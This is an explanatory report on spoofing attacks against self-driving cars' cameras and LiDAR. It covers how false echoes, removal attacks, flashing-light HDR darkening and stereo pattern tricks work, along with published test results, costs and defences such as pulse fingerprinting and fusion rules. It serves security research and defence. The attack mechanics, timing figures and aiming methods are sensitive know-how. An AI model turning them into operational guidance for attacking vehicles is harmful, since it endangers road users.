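# Sensor spoofing and conflicting camera and LiDAR inputs in self-driving agents

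## How does a driving agent use its sensors, and where can an attacker interfere?

A self-driving car chooses its steering, throttle and braking from what its sensors report about the road. Nearly all such cars carry cameras. Many also carry radar and LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Sensor spoofing means making a sensor, or the data stream behind it, report something false, such as a vehicle in an empty lane. The driving software has little else to go on, so a false report can become a wrong manoeuvre. Research on the problem is about a decade old and fairly large: Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, picked out 121 papers for close study, most of them from 2015 onwards. (SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge", the name security researchers give to a survey of their field.)

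For example, a car travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a truck stopped in its lane 60 metres ahead. Braking firmly at 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 22.5 metres to stop, plus 7.5 metres for the half-second before the brakes take effect. It must therefore start to brake before the gap shrinks to 30 metres. That leaves two seconds, in which a sensor running at ten frames per second delivers twenty frames.

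### What cameras and LiDAR measure

A camera records the colour and brightness of the light arriving from each direction, which is enough to tell a truck from a bridge, read a sign or see that brake lights are on. It does not measure distance, so software has to infer how far away the truck is from its apparent size, perspective, motion between frames or a second camera. This inference gets worse in darkness and glare.

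LiDAR measures distance directly. A pulse that bounces off the truck returns after 0.4 microseconds, and half that time multiplied by the speed of light gives 60 metres. Thousands of these measurements make up a point cloud, a set of 3D points on the surfaces around the car. The points don't record colour or text, and they become sparser with distance, so a distant truck may appear as a small cluster. Fog, heavy rain and snow degrade LiDAR, and Zhang and colleagues note that these conditions also degrade attacks on it.

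In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo argues for using both cameras and LiDAR, plus radar, which tracks velocity and works through rain, fog and dust that obscure a camera. Waymo runs driverless taxis and concludes from its mileage that cameras alone are not enough. The company has a stake in that conclusion, and its record shows that the combination works but doesn't show that a camera-only car can't. Tesla has chosen to rely on cameras.

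A car with several sensors needs to end up with one truck, not two. Sensor fusion combines the modalities (a modality is one kind of sensor input) into a single estimate of the scene, and it can do so at different depths:

- Early fusion joins the raw data. Software might project the LiDAR points onto the camera image, so that some pixels also carry a distance, and pass the result to one network.
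- Middle fusion gives each modality its own encoder, a network that turns an image or a point cloud into features (arrays of learned numbers), and merges the features.
- Late fusion runs a complete detector on each modality and then matches the two lists of objects.

With late fusion, if spoofing leaves a truck in the camera's list but not in the LiDAR's, the disagreement is explicit and a programmer can write a rule for it. With early or middle fusion, the network combines the conflicting data into shared features, and no component has to flag the conflict. Papers use these terms loosely. For example, Xiong and Chang (2026), in *STA*, apply "early fusion" to a network that joins the outputs of two encoders, which fits the middle category above.

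### From sensor data to brakes

A modular driving system splits the work into stages, and engineers can inspect the data passed between them. *SoK* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022), an earlier survey that covers drones and warehouse vehicles as well as cars, describes the chain as sensor data z, an estimated state x and a control output u. The state consists of the vehicle's own condition, such as position and speed, and its surroundings, such as obstacles and lanes.

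In the truck scene, perception turns z into a box labelled "truck", 60 metres ahead. Tracking links the boxes from successive frames into one object and estimates that the truck is standing still, because the gap closes at the car's own speed. Prediction extends that estimate over the next few seconds. Planning compares the truck's predicted position with the car's intended path and schedules the braking, and control turns the plan into brake pressure. Localisation, which estimates where the car is, runs in parallel and often uses the same LiDAR, so false points can shift the car's estimated position on its map as well as the perceived positions of objects around it.

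An end-to-end policy replaces the chain with one network. A policy is a function, usually a neural network, that maps an agent's observations to its actions. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a current example, which takes images from several cameras and a record of the car's recent motion and outputs 64 future waypoints at ten per second, a little over six seconds of driving. For the stopped truck, the right output is waypoints that get closer together and end short of its bumper. Engineers like this approach because they can train the whole network jointly on driving data and don't have to design the interfaces by hand. The drawback is that the network may not produce a box marked "truck" that a person or a program could check.

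Several companies build something in between. The model in Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) has an encoder that fuses camera, LiDAR and radar data over time and passes on both learned features and explicit objects. According to Waymo, a separate onboard layer then checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a sponsored report in 日経ビジネス電子版 Special on an industry event in Japan, describes an in-car design from NVIDIA that runs a classical system and a reasoning network side by side, with an arbitration layer that picks between their trajectories. A checker like these protects against spoofing only to the extent that its inputs are independent of those used to propose the trajectory. If it reads the same object list that is missing the truck, it will pass a trajectory that runs through the truck.

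The attack literature has not caught up with these designs. Xu and colleagues excluded end-to-end systems in 2022 because they considered them academic and not ready for commercial use. Zhang and colleagues also exclude them and assume the modular chain. In November 2026, though, Tesla began to ship version 15 of its driver-assistance software, which still requires the driver to watch the road. The company describes it as an upgrade to every part of an end-to-end driving network (*Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US*, 2026). Much of what researchers know about how a false reading travels through a car therefore concerns the modular architecture, which part of the industry is leaving.

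### How reinforcement learning produces a driving policy

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy by trial and error to maximise a reward. At each step t the agent receives an observation o, which for the car might be a camera image, a point cloud and its own speed. The policy π returns an action a, here steering and throttle or brake. The simulator moves the world forward and returns a reward r. A simple reward would add a little for each metre of progress, subtract a little for harsh braking and subtract a great deal for hitting the truck. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected sum

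J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where the discount factor γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Its value is not a detail. A car that never brakes hits the truck after four seconds, or forty steps at ten decisions a second. With γ = 0.99 the collision penalty still carries about two thirds of its weight at the first step; with γ = 0.9 it carries about 1.5%, and the policy has almost no reason to brake early.

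A driving agent observes only part of the state of the world, a limitation called partial observability. A single image does not show how fast anything is moving, and a truck hides whatever is in front of it. Human and automated drivers cope by remembering and guessing. An attacker deliberately makes the agent's observations less accurate by changing what it observes without changing the road itself. Theorists model this as a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP).

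Experiments with continuous steering and throttle often use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) or Soft Actor-Critic (SAC). PPO collects driving experience with the current policy and estimates each action's advantage A, which is how much better the outcome was than the policy's average from that situation. It then makes the better actions more likely, in small steps. If ρ is the new probability of an action divided by the old one, PPO maximises the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)A), so moving ρ further outside a narrow band around 1 does not increase the objective. SAC stores and reuses past experience. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the long-run reward of an action, and the policy learns to choose actions with high predicted reward, with a bonus for randomness that keeps it exploring.

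Xiong and Chang attack policies of both kinds in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Each policy receives one front-camera image, the car's speed and a few waypoints along the route, but no LiDAR data, and outputs steering and throttle. The PPO policy trained for 440,000 steps and the SAC policy for 235,000, both on clean observations only. During training, neither policy received an image and a speed reading from different moments, so neither had a chance to learn from the reward how to handle that mismatch.

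### Where RL is in use

For a long time, reinforcement learning for driving was studied mostly in simulators. Talpaert, Sobh and colleagues (2019) found in *Exploring applications of deep reinforcement learning for real-world autonomous driving systems* that most of the work used toy examples. In one of the few road results they reported, a car from the start-up Wayve learned to follow a lane for 250 metres.

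Commercial developers now use RL, usually as a second stage of training. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common approach in which a network first learns to imitate recorded human driving. Imitation alone leaves the network fragile, because small errors add up once its own actions determine what it sees next, and recordings contain few examples of recovery. RL then refines the network with rewards for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, keeping a safe time gap, making progress and driving smoothly. Most methods in the survey use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several candidate outputs for the same scene, scores each one and reinforces those that score above the group's average. PPO appears mainly where developers have also trained a reward model or a critic.

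Waymo says it trains its driving model with RL in a simulator, where a separate critic model helps supply the feedback. Tesla's spring 2026 release notes for FSD v14.3, reprinted in Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14.3 rolls out with MLIR rewrite, 20% faster reactions*, list an upgraded RL stage with hard examples from the customer fleet and added rewards for "proactive safety".

Developers also use RL to train vision-language-action models, which grew out of image-and-text models and now output trajectories, often with a written explanation. In *Alpamayo-R1*, the RL stage improved the quality of the model's reasoning by 45%, as graded by another large model, and the agreement between its reasoning and actions by 37%. On the road, the system responded in 99 milliseconds, in which time the car in the truck scene would travel a metre and a half. Its successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters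 and was also trained with RL. NVIDIA opened it to commercial use in August 2026, chiefly as a teacher model that runs in data centres and that developers distil into smaller models for the car.

According to *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the older difficulties persist: RL needs a lot of experience, rewards are hard to design, and systems are hard to move from simulator to road. Yang and colleagues add that real-vehicle results are scarce and hard to compare because vehicles, sensors and metrics differ between papers.

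Two differences between driving agents matter when reading attack experiments. First, a small PPO or SAC policy trained from scratch in CARLA only loosely resembles a large network trained first on human driving. Second, the Alpamayo models take camera input but not LiDAR, so camera and LiDAR inputs can conflict in a car like Waymo's but not inside those models. In the Alpamayo models, a conflict would have to be between cameras, or between the cameras and the car's own motion data.

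### Where an attacker can interfere

Data about the truck passes through four places on its way to a decision, and each asks something different of an attacker.

The outermost point of attack is the light that reaches the sensor. An attacker can send laser pulses that a LiDAR registers as echoes, project a pattern onto the road or stick a printed patch on a vehicle. In the standard setting for spoofing research, as Xu and colleagues define it, the attacker can only alter the surroundings or interfere with the signals, and cannot enter the car, change its settings or install software. They estimate that the laser equipment costs over $1,000 and is larger than a mug, while a sticker costs under $100. Both work from more than five metres away, but a person in the car could notice the sticker.

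An attacker outside the car can also target the sensor's electronics. Electromagnetic interference can alter a LiDAR's point cloud or switch the unit off, and sound at the right frequency can disturb a camera's stabiliser and blur the picture. Zhang and colleagues consider the acoustic attack hard to carry out in practice because it needs close range and careful alignment, and shielding or background noise can defeat it.

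Sensor data passes through the in-vehicle network and the middleware, the software that carries messages between programs. To match a camera frame with a LiDAR scan, middleware typically compares their timestamps and accepts the pair if the difference is below a set tolerance. Xiong and Chang point out that this check uses only the message headers, not the content. An attacker who gains access to the network or middleware, for example through a compromised component, can hold back, swap or relabel messages. Xu and colleagues classify such intrusions as cyber attacks and exclude them from their survey, which is one reason why research on false light and research on false messages rarely overlap.

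The innermost point where an attacker can interfere is the array of numbers that enters the neural network, after the software has decoded and scaled the image or point cloud. Many machine-learning experiments alter this array directly because it is convenient. On a real car, an attacker would need control of the driving computer or a physical trick that produces the same numbers.

Besides access, an attack requires some knowledge of its target. An attack is white-box if the attacker knows the internals of the victim's model and black-box if not. Many studies assume white-box knowledge, and Zhang and colleagues find that the black-box versions are usually weaker. They also doubt some of the studies' assumptions. For example, one satellite-positioning attack was tuned with the victim's own LiDAR data, which a stranger at the roadside would hardly have. The term "black-box" can also make an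 attacker sound weaker than it is. Xiong and Chang's attacker is black-box because it sees the policy's chosen action and none of its parameters, yet it has deep enough access to replace a whole camera frame or speed reading at will.

The main attacks compare as follows.

| Attack | Access it needs | Knowledge it needs | Effect in the truck scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing that adds an object | A line of sight to the sensor, or a surface in its view | How the LiDAR times its pulses; for camera patches, often the detector's internals | On a day with no truck, one appears in the lane |
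| Removal: spoofing that hides a real object | A line of sight to the sensor, held over many frames | The sensor's behaviour and the truck's position | The truck vanishes from the LiDAR data, the image or both |
| Replay: genuine old data in place of current data | Usually a foothold in the network or middleware, plus recordings | Message formats; nothing about the model | A recording of the empty lane covers the truck |
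| Delay: a stream that runs some frames behind | A foothold that can hold messages back or alter timestamps | Nothing about the model, though watching the car's actions helps with timing | A LiDAR stream ten frames late places the truck 15 metres too far away |
| Jamming: noise that drowns the signal | A strong source within range | Roughly which signals the sensor uses | The sensor returns noise or nothing |
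| Small digital perturbation | Write access to the numbers entering the network | The model's internals, or many observations of its outputs | The image looks normal, but the network no longer responds to the truck |

Xu and colleagues leave out jamming because it blocks data instead of shaping it, which gives the attacker little control and makes the attack easy to notice. Replay and delay attacks are harder to notice because each frame is a true recording from a working sensor. The frame is only out of date, so inspecting it alone reveals nothing wrong. Researchers often limit such attacks with an attack budget, a cap on the number or size of the changes in one episode, because success by an attacker who can change everything all the time proves little.

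### A false reading on its way to the brakes

A false reading does harm only if the later stages fail to filter it out. Zhang and colleagues trace how an attack passes through these stages using graphs whose links carry conditions. In their worked example, which is close to the truck scene, a LiDAR attack creates a ghost vehicle ahead and the car brakes unnecessarily. The direct route needs a ghost near enough to require hard braking at once, but placing one within five metres of a modern LiDAR remains difficult. A longer route looks more practical. The attacker creates a moving ghost at medium range, the tracking stage registers it as a vehicle, the prediction stage extends its path until it crosses the car's, and the planner brakes hard to avoid the predicted collision.

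The tracker also makes it harder to hide the real truck. Trackers tolerate occasional missed detections, because sensors miss objects even when they aren't under attack, so suppressing the truck in only some frames may have no effect. The same tolerance helps an attacker create a ghost object, because tracking can smooth intermittent false detections into a steady object.

Both routes also depend on how the system combines camera and LiDAR data. The camera still shows an empty lane where the LiDAR detects a ghost, or a truck that the LiDAR has lost, so the attack succeeds only if the LiDAR's error dominates the combined estimate. Researchers have seldom checked this. Only four of the survey's 59 attacks on object detection or localisation were tested on a system with sensor fusion. Two experts drew each graph using their own judgement and settled their differences, so the graphs show which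 routes are plausible but not how often they succeed.

Nobody can draw the same graph for an end-to-end policy, because it has no separate tracker or object list to inspect. If the truck disappears from half of the policy's input, the effect shows up in the waypoints, and researchers have to feed in the false data and see where the car goes to find out what that effect is.

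## How are false camera and LiDAR signals produced, and how well does this work on real sensors?

A roadside attacker has to falsify sensor data with light or radio waves, usually aimed at a small sensor on a moving car. Attack equipment and sensors have both improved a great deal since 2015, so an attack that worked on an older LiDAR in a laboratory may not work on a current one on a road.

### How a false echo becomes a false distance

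The calculation that put the truck at 60 metres has a simple formula:

d = c × t / 2

Here d is the distance, c is the speed of light, about 300 million metres per second, and t is the time of flight, the delay between a pulse and its echo. An echo that arrives 67 nanoseconds after the pulse gives a distance of 300,000,000 × 0.000000067 / 2, or about 10 metres. A basic LiDAR does not check where the light came from, so if a flash of the right colour reaches its detector 67 nanoseconds after a pulse, it records a surface 10 metres away in the direction it is scanning.

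An attacker sets the distance of a false LiDAR point by timing the flash, and each extra 6.7 nanoseconds of delay moves the point a metre farther away. The flash also has to arrive within the sensor's detection window, which lasts 1.33 microseconds for a LiDAR with a range of 200 metres.

In the simplest attack, the attacker detects a LiDAR pulse and sends one back. This can only create false points further away than the attacker, because the attacker sends nothing until the LiDAR's pulse arrives. To place a false point closer to the car than that, the attacker must send a pulse before the LiDAR's pulse arrives, which means predicting when the LiDAR will fire and where it will be pointing. Older LiDARs fire in a fixed pattern that an attacker can learn.

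### From fake walls to fake cars

*Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors* (Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues, 2015) describes attacks on a commercial LiDAR, the ibeo LUX 3, using equipment that cost less than $60. The team worked indoors, with a real wall one metre from the sensor, and made copies of the wall appear at 40, 50 and 70 metres. The LiDAR's tracking software labelled the copies as large unknown objects and sometimes as cars, but it could not track them consistently and gave one copy three identity numbers in under half a second. The team never made a false object appear closer than 20 metres. They attributed this to a 64-nanosecond delay in their cables and circuits, but by the formula above, that delay accounts for only about 10 of the 20 metres.

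In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), Cao, Xiao and colleagues fed spoofed LiDAR points into the perception software of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system. None of their direct attempts made the software detect an obstacle, because a real car seven metres ahead returns many more points than they spoofed, over a much wider angle.

They then designed patterns of points to exploit weaknesses in the detector. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), by Sun, Cao and colleagues, describes a more general weakness. Distant and half-hidden cars return few points, so a useful detector has to accept sparse clusters as cars. An attacker can exploit this by placing such a cluster five to eight metres ahead of the target car. In Baidu's simulator, a false car that close makes a fast-moving car brake hard. Both attacks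 used at most 200 false points.

Attackers can also use false points against localisation, as in *SLAMSpoof* (2025) and *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026). Zhang and colleagues list another attack in which false points slow the LiDAR detector, so its output arrives late.

### Making a real object disappear

Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2023), in *You Can't See Me*, exploited two ordinary features of LiDAR systems to hide real objects, which seems harder than faking them because real objects do return echoes. When several echoes return from one pulse, the sensor normally keeps the strongest. The sensor or the software that processes its data also discards points that seem very close to the sensor, because these often come from rain or the car's own roof. The cut-off was 40 centimetres in the Velodyne VLP-16 they tested and 90 centimetres in Apollo's software.

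The attacker sends a false echo that is stronger than the truck's and timed to appear closer than the filter's cut-off distance. The sensor keeps the false echo instead of the real one, and the filter then deletes it. This leaves no point in that direction, as if the pulse had hit nothing.

Indoors, a spoofer 2.5 metres from the sensor could remove every point across a horizontal angle of 45 degrees. At about 80 points per degree, that is about 3,600 points, compared with the 200 that earlier attacks could add. In recorded street scenes with obstacles 6 to 28 metres away, an attacker needed only 8 degrees to cover a pedestrian completely and 24 degrees to cover a car. Apollo's detector stopped detecting the cars at 15 degrees, while some of their points still remained. The attack also lowered detection rates in systems that fuse LiDAR with cameras.

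Outdoors, the effect weakened with distance, up to the 10 metres the team tested, and was weaker by day than by night, possibly because sunlight contains the same infrared light that the LiDAR uses. The team also drove a car towards a traffic cone at about 5 km/h while a camera-guided mount aimed the laser. The attack removed at least 90% of the cone's points 92.7% of the time, and all of them 83.6% of the time. Most misses came from imprecise aiming. These misses matter because a tracker can keep track of the cone between the moments when it is visible. In the attack graphs of Zhang and colleagues, an attack must also last until the car is close in order to cause a collision.

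### Aiming at a fast car

Removal worked at walking pace. At 100 metres, however, a one-degree aiming error misses by 1.7 metres, and the earlier method of finding the LiDAR with an ordinary camera failed at only 10 metres because the sensor looked too small. In 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues set out to solve these problems in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*.

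A LiDAR must emit light to work, so it shows up on an infrared camera as a bright spot, day or night, whatever the model. The spoofing system uses a motor to keep its lasers pointed at that spot, and the beam is wide enough to tolerate small aiming errors. At 20 to 30 metres, the system removed 97% of the pedestrian's points with two beams and 63% with one.

The team tested the system on a straight, flat private road. A person drove a LiDAR-equipped car at up to 60 km/h towards a pedestrian standing two metres to the side of the lane, and the attack began from as far as 110 metres away. The table shows the results at 60 km/h for two recent LiDARs, and how often the detector found the pedestrian without an attack.

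| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon: attack success | Livox Horizon: detection without attack | Hesai AT128: attack success | Hesai AT128: detection without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 89% | 100% | 70% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 100% | 50% | 49% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 100% | 72% | 50% |
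| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 32% |

The Horizon result is strong because the attack hid the pedestrian until the car was roughly 20 metres away, which is about the distance a car at 60 km/h needs to brake, excluding reaction time. The attack was no less effective at higher speeds. The AT128 result is much harder to interpret at close range. At 20 to 30 metres, the detector found the pedestrian in only 49% of cases without an attack, so a 50% success rate is little evidence of what the attack added.

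Adding a fake object at speed gave more mixed results. Against an older LiDAR with a fixed firing pattern, the system created a ghost wall of about 1,000 points at 20 to 30 metres ahead of the car. Within 10 metres, the average fell to 410 points. A real wall would return more points as the car approached, but this difference may not help the car much, since a few frames of the ghost can be enough to trigger hard braking.

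Sato and colleagues also attacked a small vehicle that was driving itself with Autoware, another open-source driving system. Without the attack, the vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable dummy car. When the attack hid the dummy, the vehicle drove into it. When they projected a ghost wall instead, the vehicle stopped until the attack ended. These runs show that false LiDAR signals can affect a real vehicle's braking, but the conditions were easy. The tests took place at night, at no more than 5 km/h for the hidden dummy and 15 km/h for the ghost wall, with an older LiDAR and software that found obstacles by clustering LiDAR points. The team did not test a self-driving vehicle at high speed or one with a newer LiDAR.

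### What newer LiDARs change

Petit and colleagues proposed some defences in 2015. A LiDAR could vary the interval between its pulses unpredictably, or occasionally skip a pulse and check for an echo, which would have to be false. It could also accept echoes for a shorter time after each pulse, but halving that window would cut a 200-metre range to 100 metres.

Many newer LiDARs randomise their firing times, a feature manufacturers added to stop LiDARs on nearby cars from interfering with one another. It also works well against any attack that depends on predicting when the LiDAR will fire. A timing error of 67 nanoseconds moves a false point by 10 metres, so an attacker who has to guess the firing time cannot build a convincing false wall or keep false echoes inside the 40-centimetre zone that the 2023 removal attack needs.

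Randomisation does not stop an attacker who does not try to synchronise. The attack on the Livox Horizon, which was close to jamming, sent a rapid stream of strong pulses. False echoes at random distances replaced the real ones, scattering the pedestrian's points. Sato and colleagues say software should be able to recognise the distinctive pattern of the resulting noise, and they suggest that the car slow down when the software detects it.

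Some LiDARs use pulse fingerprinting, in which the sensor sends pulses in pairs, varies the gap between them, and accepts only echoes with the same gap. On two Hesai models, this limited the rapid-pulse attack to removing at most about 20% of the points. An adapted version of the attack concentrated its pulses on the time when the LiDAR was scanning the target, so that some matched the gap by chance. In a static indoor test, it removed 96% of the points on one model and 100% on the other within a 20-degree-wide window.

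In the adapted attack, the laser has to pause between bursts or it overheats and loses power, and on one of the two models removal fell to 38% when the team widened the window to 60 degrees. The attacker also has to detect the LiDAR's light to know when to fire, and the receiver often missed it at long range.

Fingerprinting also varies in quality. On a third model, the Livox Mid-360, the check was so loose that the basic attack removed every point in the window. Manufacturers can't simply make fingerprints longer and more complex, because extra pulses require either more laser power, which eye safety limits, or a shorter range. Newswise's *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks* reports that researchers including Sato tested nine commercial LiDARs in 2024 and found weaknesses in both older and newer generations. The new features have made attacks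 harder and ruled out the most precise ones, but some attacks still work.

### Attacks on LiDAR without a laser

Electromagnetic interference can alter LiDAR data without any light entering the lens. According to the abstract reprinted in Security Boulevard's *NDSS 2025 PhantomLiDAR Cross Modality Signal Injection Attacks Against LiDAR* (2025), researchers used it to add and remove points. They demonstrated the attack on five commercial LiDARs and ran feasibility tests with moving targets.

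A mirror can produce false LiDAR signals without power or electronics. A flat mirror deflects most of each pulse, so its surface may return no echo and leave a hole in the point cloud. If the deflected pulse hits something and comes back by the same route, the LiDAR records a point straight ahead, at a distance equal to the full one-way path. With a mirror 20 metres ahead and a wall 10 metres to the side of it, the point appears 30 metres ahead, where there may be only open road. Petit and colleagues noted this weakness in 2015, and *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) treats it as a deliberate attack. Timing randomisation and fingerprinting should not help, because the echo is the LiDAR's own pulse with the right timing. But the attacker has little control once the mirror is in place, because the false point moves or disappears as the car's angle to the mirror changes.

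### Shining light at a camera

The crudest attack on a camera is to dazzle it. Petit and colleagues tried this on a MobilEye driver-assistance camera at distances of up to two metres. A camera adjusts its exposure to the brightness of the scene, but a sudden strong light can exceed its range of adjustment or make the image useless while it adapts. In a dark room, an array of infrared lamps half a metre away, whose light is invisible to people, almost wiped out the image while it was on. The camera recovered 0.3 seconds after the array was switched off. But in a lit room, most of the lamps had little lasting effect.

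A visible laser pointer worked in both settings, and the camera did not recover while the beam was on it. When the team played dashcam footage to the camera, the laser stopped it from reporting the vehicle ahead. But the beam was only 1.5 millimetres wide and the lens about 5 millimetres, so the lens is very hard to hit by hand on a moving car. An infrared-blocking filter defeats the invisible lamps by day, but cameras that use infrared to see at night have to remove it after dark. Cars can also detect blinding fairly easily. For example, Sato and colleagues mention that Tesla's cars show an alert when all three front cameras malfunction.

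*Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) describes how a flashing lamp can darken a camera's image. Many cameras capture scenes with both bright and dark areas by taking short and long exposures in quick succession and merging them into one high-dynamic-range (HDR) image. This relies on the light staying constant across the exposures. A flashing lamp adds more light to some exposures than to others, so the merged image can come out darker than it would without the lamp.

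Results varied widely across the eight camera platforms tested. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half the frames were at least 80% darker than under a steady light of the same measured brightness. On a home security camera, the figure was 33.7%. Other cameras produced brighter images or lost contrast in places. On one camera that was not using HDR, 27% of frames were also at least 50% darker, so merging exposures does not explain all of the darkening.

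The test closest to driving used a comma 3X, a driver-assistance unit that runs the open-source software OpenPilot, in a parked car. The lamp stood three metres directly in front of the camera. In 23.0% of frames, the part of the image containing a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness. The areas containing a pedestrian and a speed-limit sign got brighter, with glare around them. OpenPilot's display normally showed a green path, or a red one when something blocked the way, but under attack it showed neither. The team did not examine the software's internals, so the test does not show that OpenPilot missed an object or would have driven differently.

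In simulation, the effect was strong mainly at night and dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres. By day it stayed below about 8% even at the closest settings. A car at 54 km/h covers 10 metres in two thirds of a second, so a fixed roadside lamp would have little time to affect its camera. The attack does not target cameras that capture the whole brightness range in a single shot. For cameras that combine several exposures, Domeke and colleagues propose comparing the exposures and leaving out any that is inconsistent with the rest. In their simulated night scenes, this caught all 756 corrupted exposures and cut the typical brightness error from 60% to 13%. Their unoptimised prototype took 109 milliseconds per image, which is too slow for a camera running at ten frames per second. They tested only corruption of the longest exposure.

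### Projected images and misleading patterns

Some attacks put something false in front of a working camera. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), a survey, describes an experiment in which a projector showed fake traffic signs that a vehicle's system classified as real. A single camera doesn't measure distance, so it can't directly distinguish a metal sign from a picture of one on a wall. The projection has to be bright enough to stand out, so the attack works better in the dark, and it adds no matching shape to the LiDAR's point cloud.

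Cars and robots that use two cameras side by side can estimate distance, and repeated patterns can upset that estimate. Software finds the same detail in the left and right images and measures how far it has shifted between them. The distance is

Z = f × B / s

where f is the focal length in pixels, B the gap between the cameras and s the shift in pixels. Suppose f × B is 300. A truck 30 metres away then produces a shift of 10 pixels. If the back of the truck carries stripes that repeat every 5 pixels in the image, shifts of 5 and 15 pixels match just as well. The first puts the truck at 60 metres and the second at 20.

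University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that projecting a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle caused the perception system to underestimate the distance to part of that vehicle by enough to trigger automatic braking. A small pattern in the right place was sufficient, and the team found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. A striped fence can cause the same error without an attacker. The researchers' fix makes the software recognise a repeated pattern and avoid choosing the wrong match, so it should help with both deliberate attacks and accidental errors.

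Repeating a texture is not always enough to fool depth estimation. In *DepthVanish* (2025), a printed patch with a simple repeated texture was seven metres away, and the estimate was nearly correct at 7.1 metres. The attack succeeded only after the researchers put regular gaps between the repeats and optimised the gaps and texture together. These patches misled two modern depth networks and, in real conditions, a commercial depth camera. Both the pattern and the matching method seem to matter, which would explain why simple stripes succeed in one test and fail in another.

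A flat patch may also stop working when viewed from another angle, so Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2026), in *Cheating Stereo Matching*, cover a whole object with a camouflage texture meant to work from many viewpoints. *DoubleStar* uses a bright light source to cause lens flare in both cameras, which the matching software turns into a false obstacle.

### Has anyone done this on a public road?

None of the experiments above was a malicious attack on public traffic. Petit and colleagues worked in a laboratory, Sato and colleagues on a closed private road, and the Florida team at a controlled test site. Domeke and colleagues state that they did not interfere with traffic on public roads.

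That is less reassuring than it sounds, because when a car brakes for an object that isn't there, its operator may see only an unexplained stop. Sato and colleagues see no major technical obstacle to using their system on public roads. They spent about $2,300 on it, plus several thousand more on laboratory instruments, and they warned companies that use LiDAR before publishing. They acknowledge that commercial robotaxis may have countermeasures that outside researchers have not been able to test. Their system needs a clear view along a flat, straight road, the height of the LiDAR must be known in advance, and one unit can follow only one LiDAR at a time.

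## What does sensor fusion do when camera and LiDAR disagree?

When a car's LiDAR reports an obstacle 30 metres ahead but its camera shows open road, an attacker may be spoofing the LiDAR, or one data stream may be running late. The obstacle may also be real, and the camera's detector may have missed it because of darkness, glare or a printed patch. The fusion software receives much the same data in each case. The car may hit a real obstacle if the software discards it, while keeping a false one makes the car brake hard unnecessarily, perhaps with another car close behind.

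### Voting and matching

The simplest late-fusion rule is a vote between the two detectors, but the vote is tied whenever they disagree, so the designer has to decide in advance how to settle a tie. The table shows how four such rules handle false LiDAR data when the camera is working properly.

| Rule | LiDAR detects a ghost, camera does not | LiDAR loses a real truck, camera detects it |
|---|---|---|
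| Either sensor is enough | Car brakes for the ghost | Car brakes for the truck |
| Both sensors must agree | Car ignores the ghost | Car misses the truck |
| LiDAR has priority | Car brakes for the ghost | Car misses the truck |
| Camera has priority | Car ignores the ghost | Car brakes for the truck |

Camera priority gives the right answer in both cases only because the table contains no camera errors. If a patch hid the truck from the camera, the same rule would make the car miss it. A third sensor, such as radar, allows a two-out-of-three vote. One false reading then can't decide the outcome, as long as the other two sensors can each detect the object on their own.

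Before applying a rule, the software has to match detections of the same object. It can project the LiDAR detection onto the image and measure its overlap with the camera's box, usually by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Autoware's late fusion, for example, has used an IoU threshold of 50%. An attacker can therefore prevent a match by hiding only part of the object. If LiDAR points remain on only 40% of a truck's width, the LiDAR box covers about 40% of the camera's box, and the software treats the two as unrelated.

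### How weak evidence adds up

Software can also weigh each report by the sensor's reliability, using Bayes' rule:

odds after = odds before × LiDAR ratio × camera ratio

Each likelihood ratio compares how often the sensor would give this report with an obstacle present and how often it would do so without one. Say the LiDAR detector reports an obstacle in 80% of frames when there is one and in 4% when there isn't, a ratio of 20. The camera detector reports nothing in 18% of frames with an obstacle and in 90% without, a ratio of 1/5. If the prior odds of an obstacle are 1 to 100, a single frame gives

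1/100 × 20 × 1/5 = 0.04

These are odds of 4 to 100, or a probability of about 4%. The evidence has made an obstacle four times as likely as before, but still improbable.

The next frame contains the same conflict. If the software treats frames as independent, it multiplies the odds by four again. The estimated probability of an obstacle rises from 4% to 14%, 39%, 72% and, in the fifth frame, 91%. At ten frames per second, this takes half a second. Yet the later frames add almost no new information, because the same spoofer caused all five LiDAR reports.

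Waiting for repeated detections removes most false echoes from rain, because they seldom recur in the same place. A spoofer can defeat this filter by holding a ghost object steady, since each repeated detection makes the object more credible. The spoofer may not need all five frames. If the designer counts a collision as ten times as bad as a needless emergency stop, braking becomes the better choice once the odds that the obstacle is real reach 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%, and the system's belief passes that level in the second frame. Giving collisions more weight makes the car safer around real obstacles but also easier to stop with false ones.

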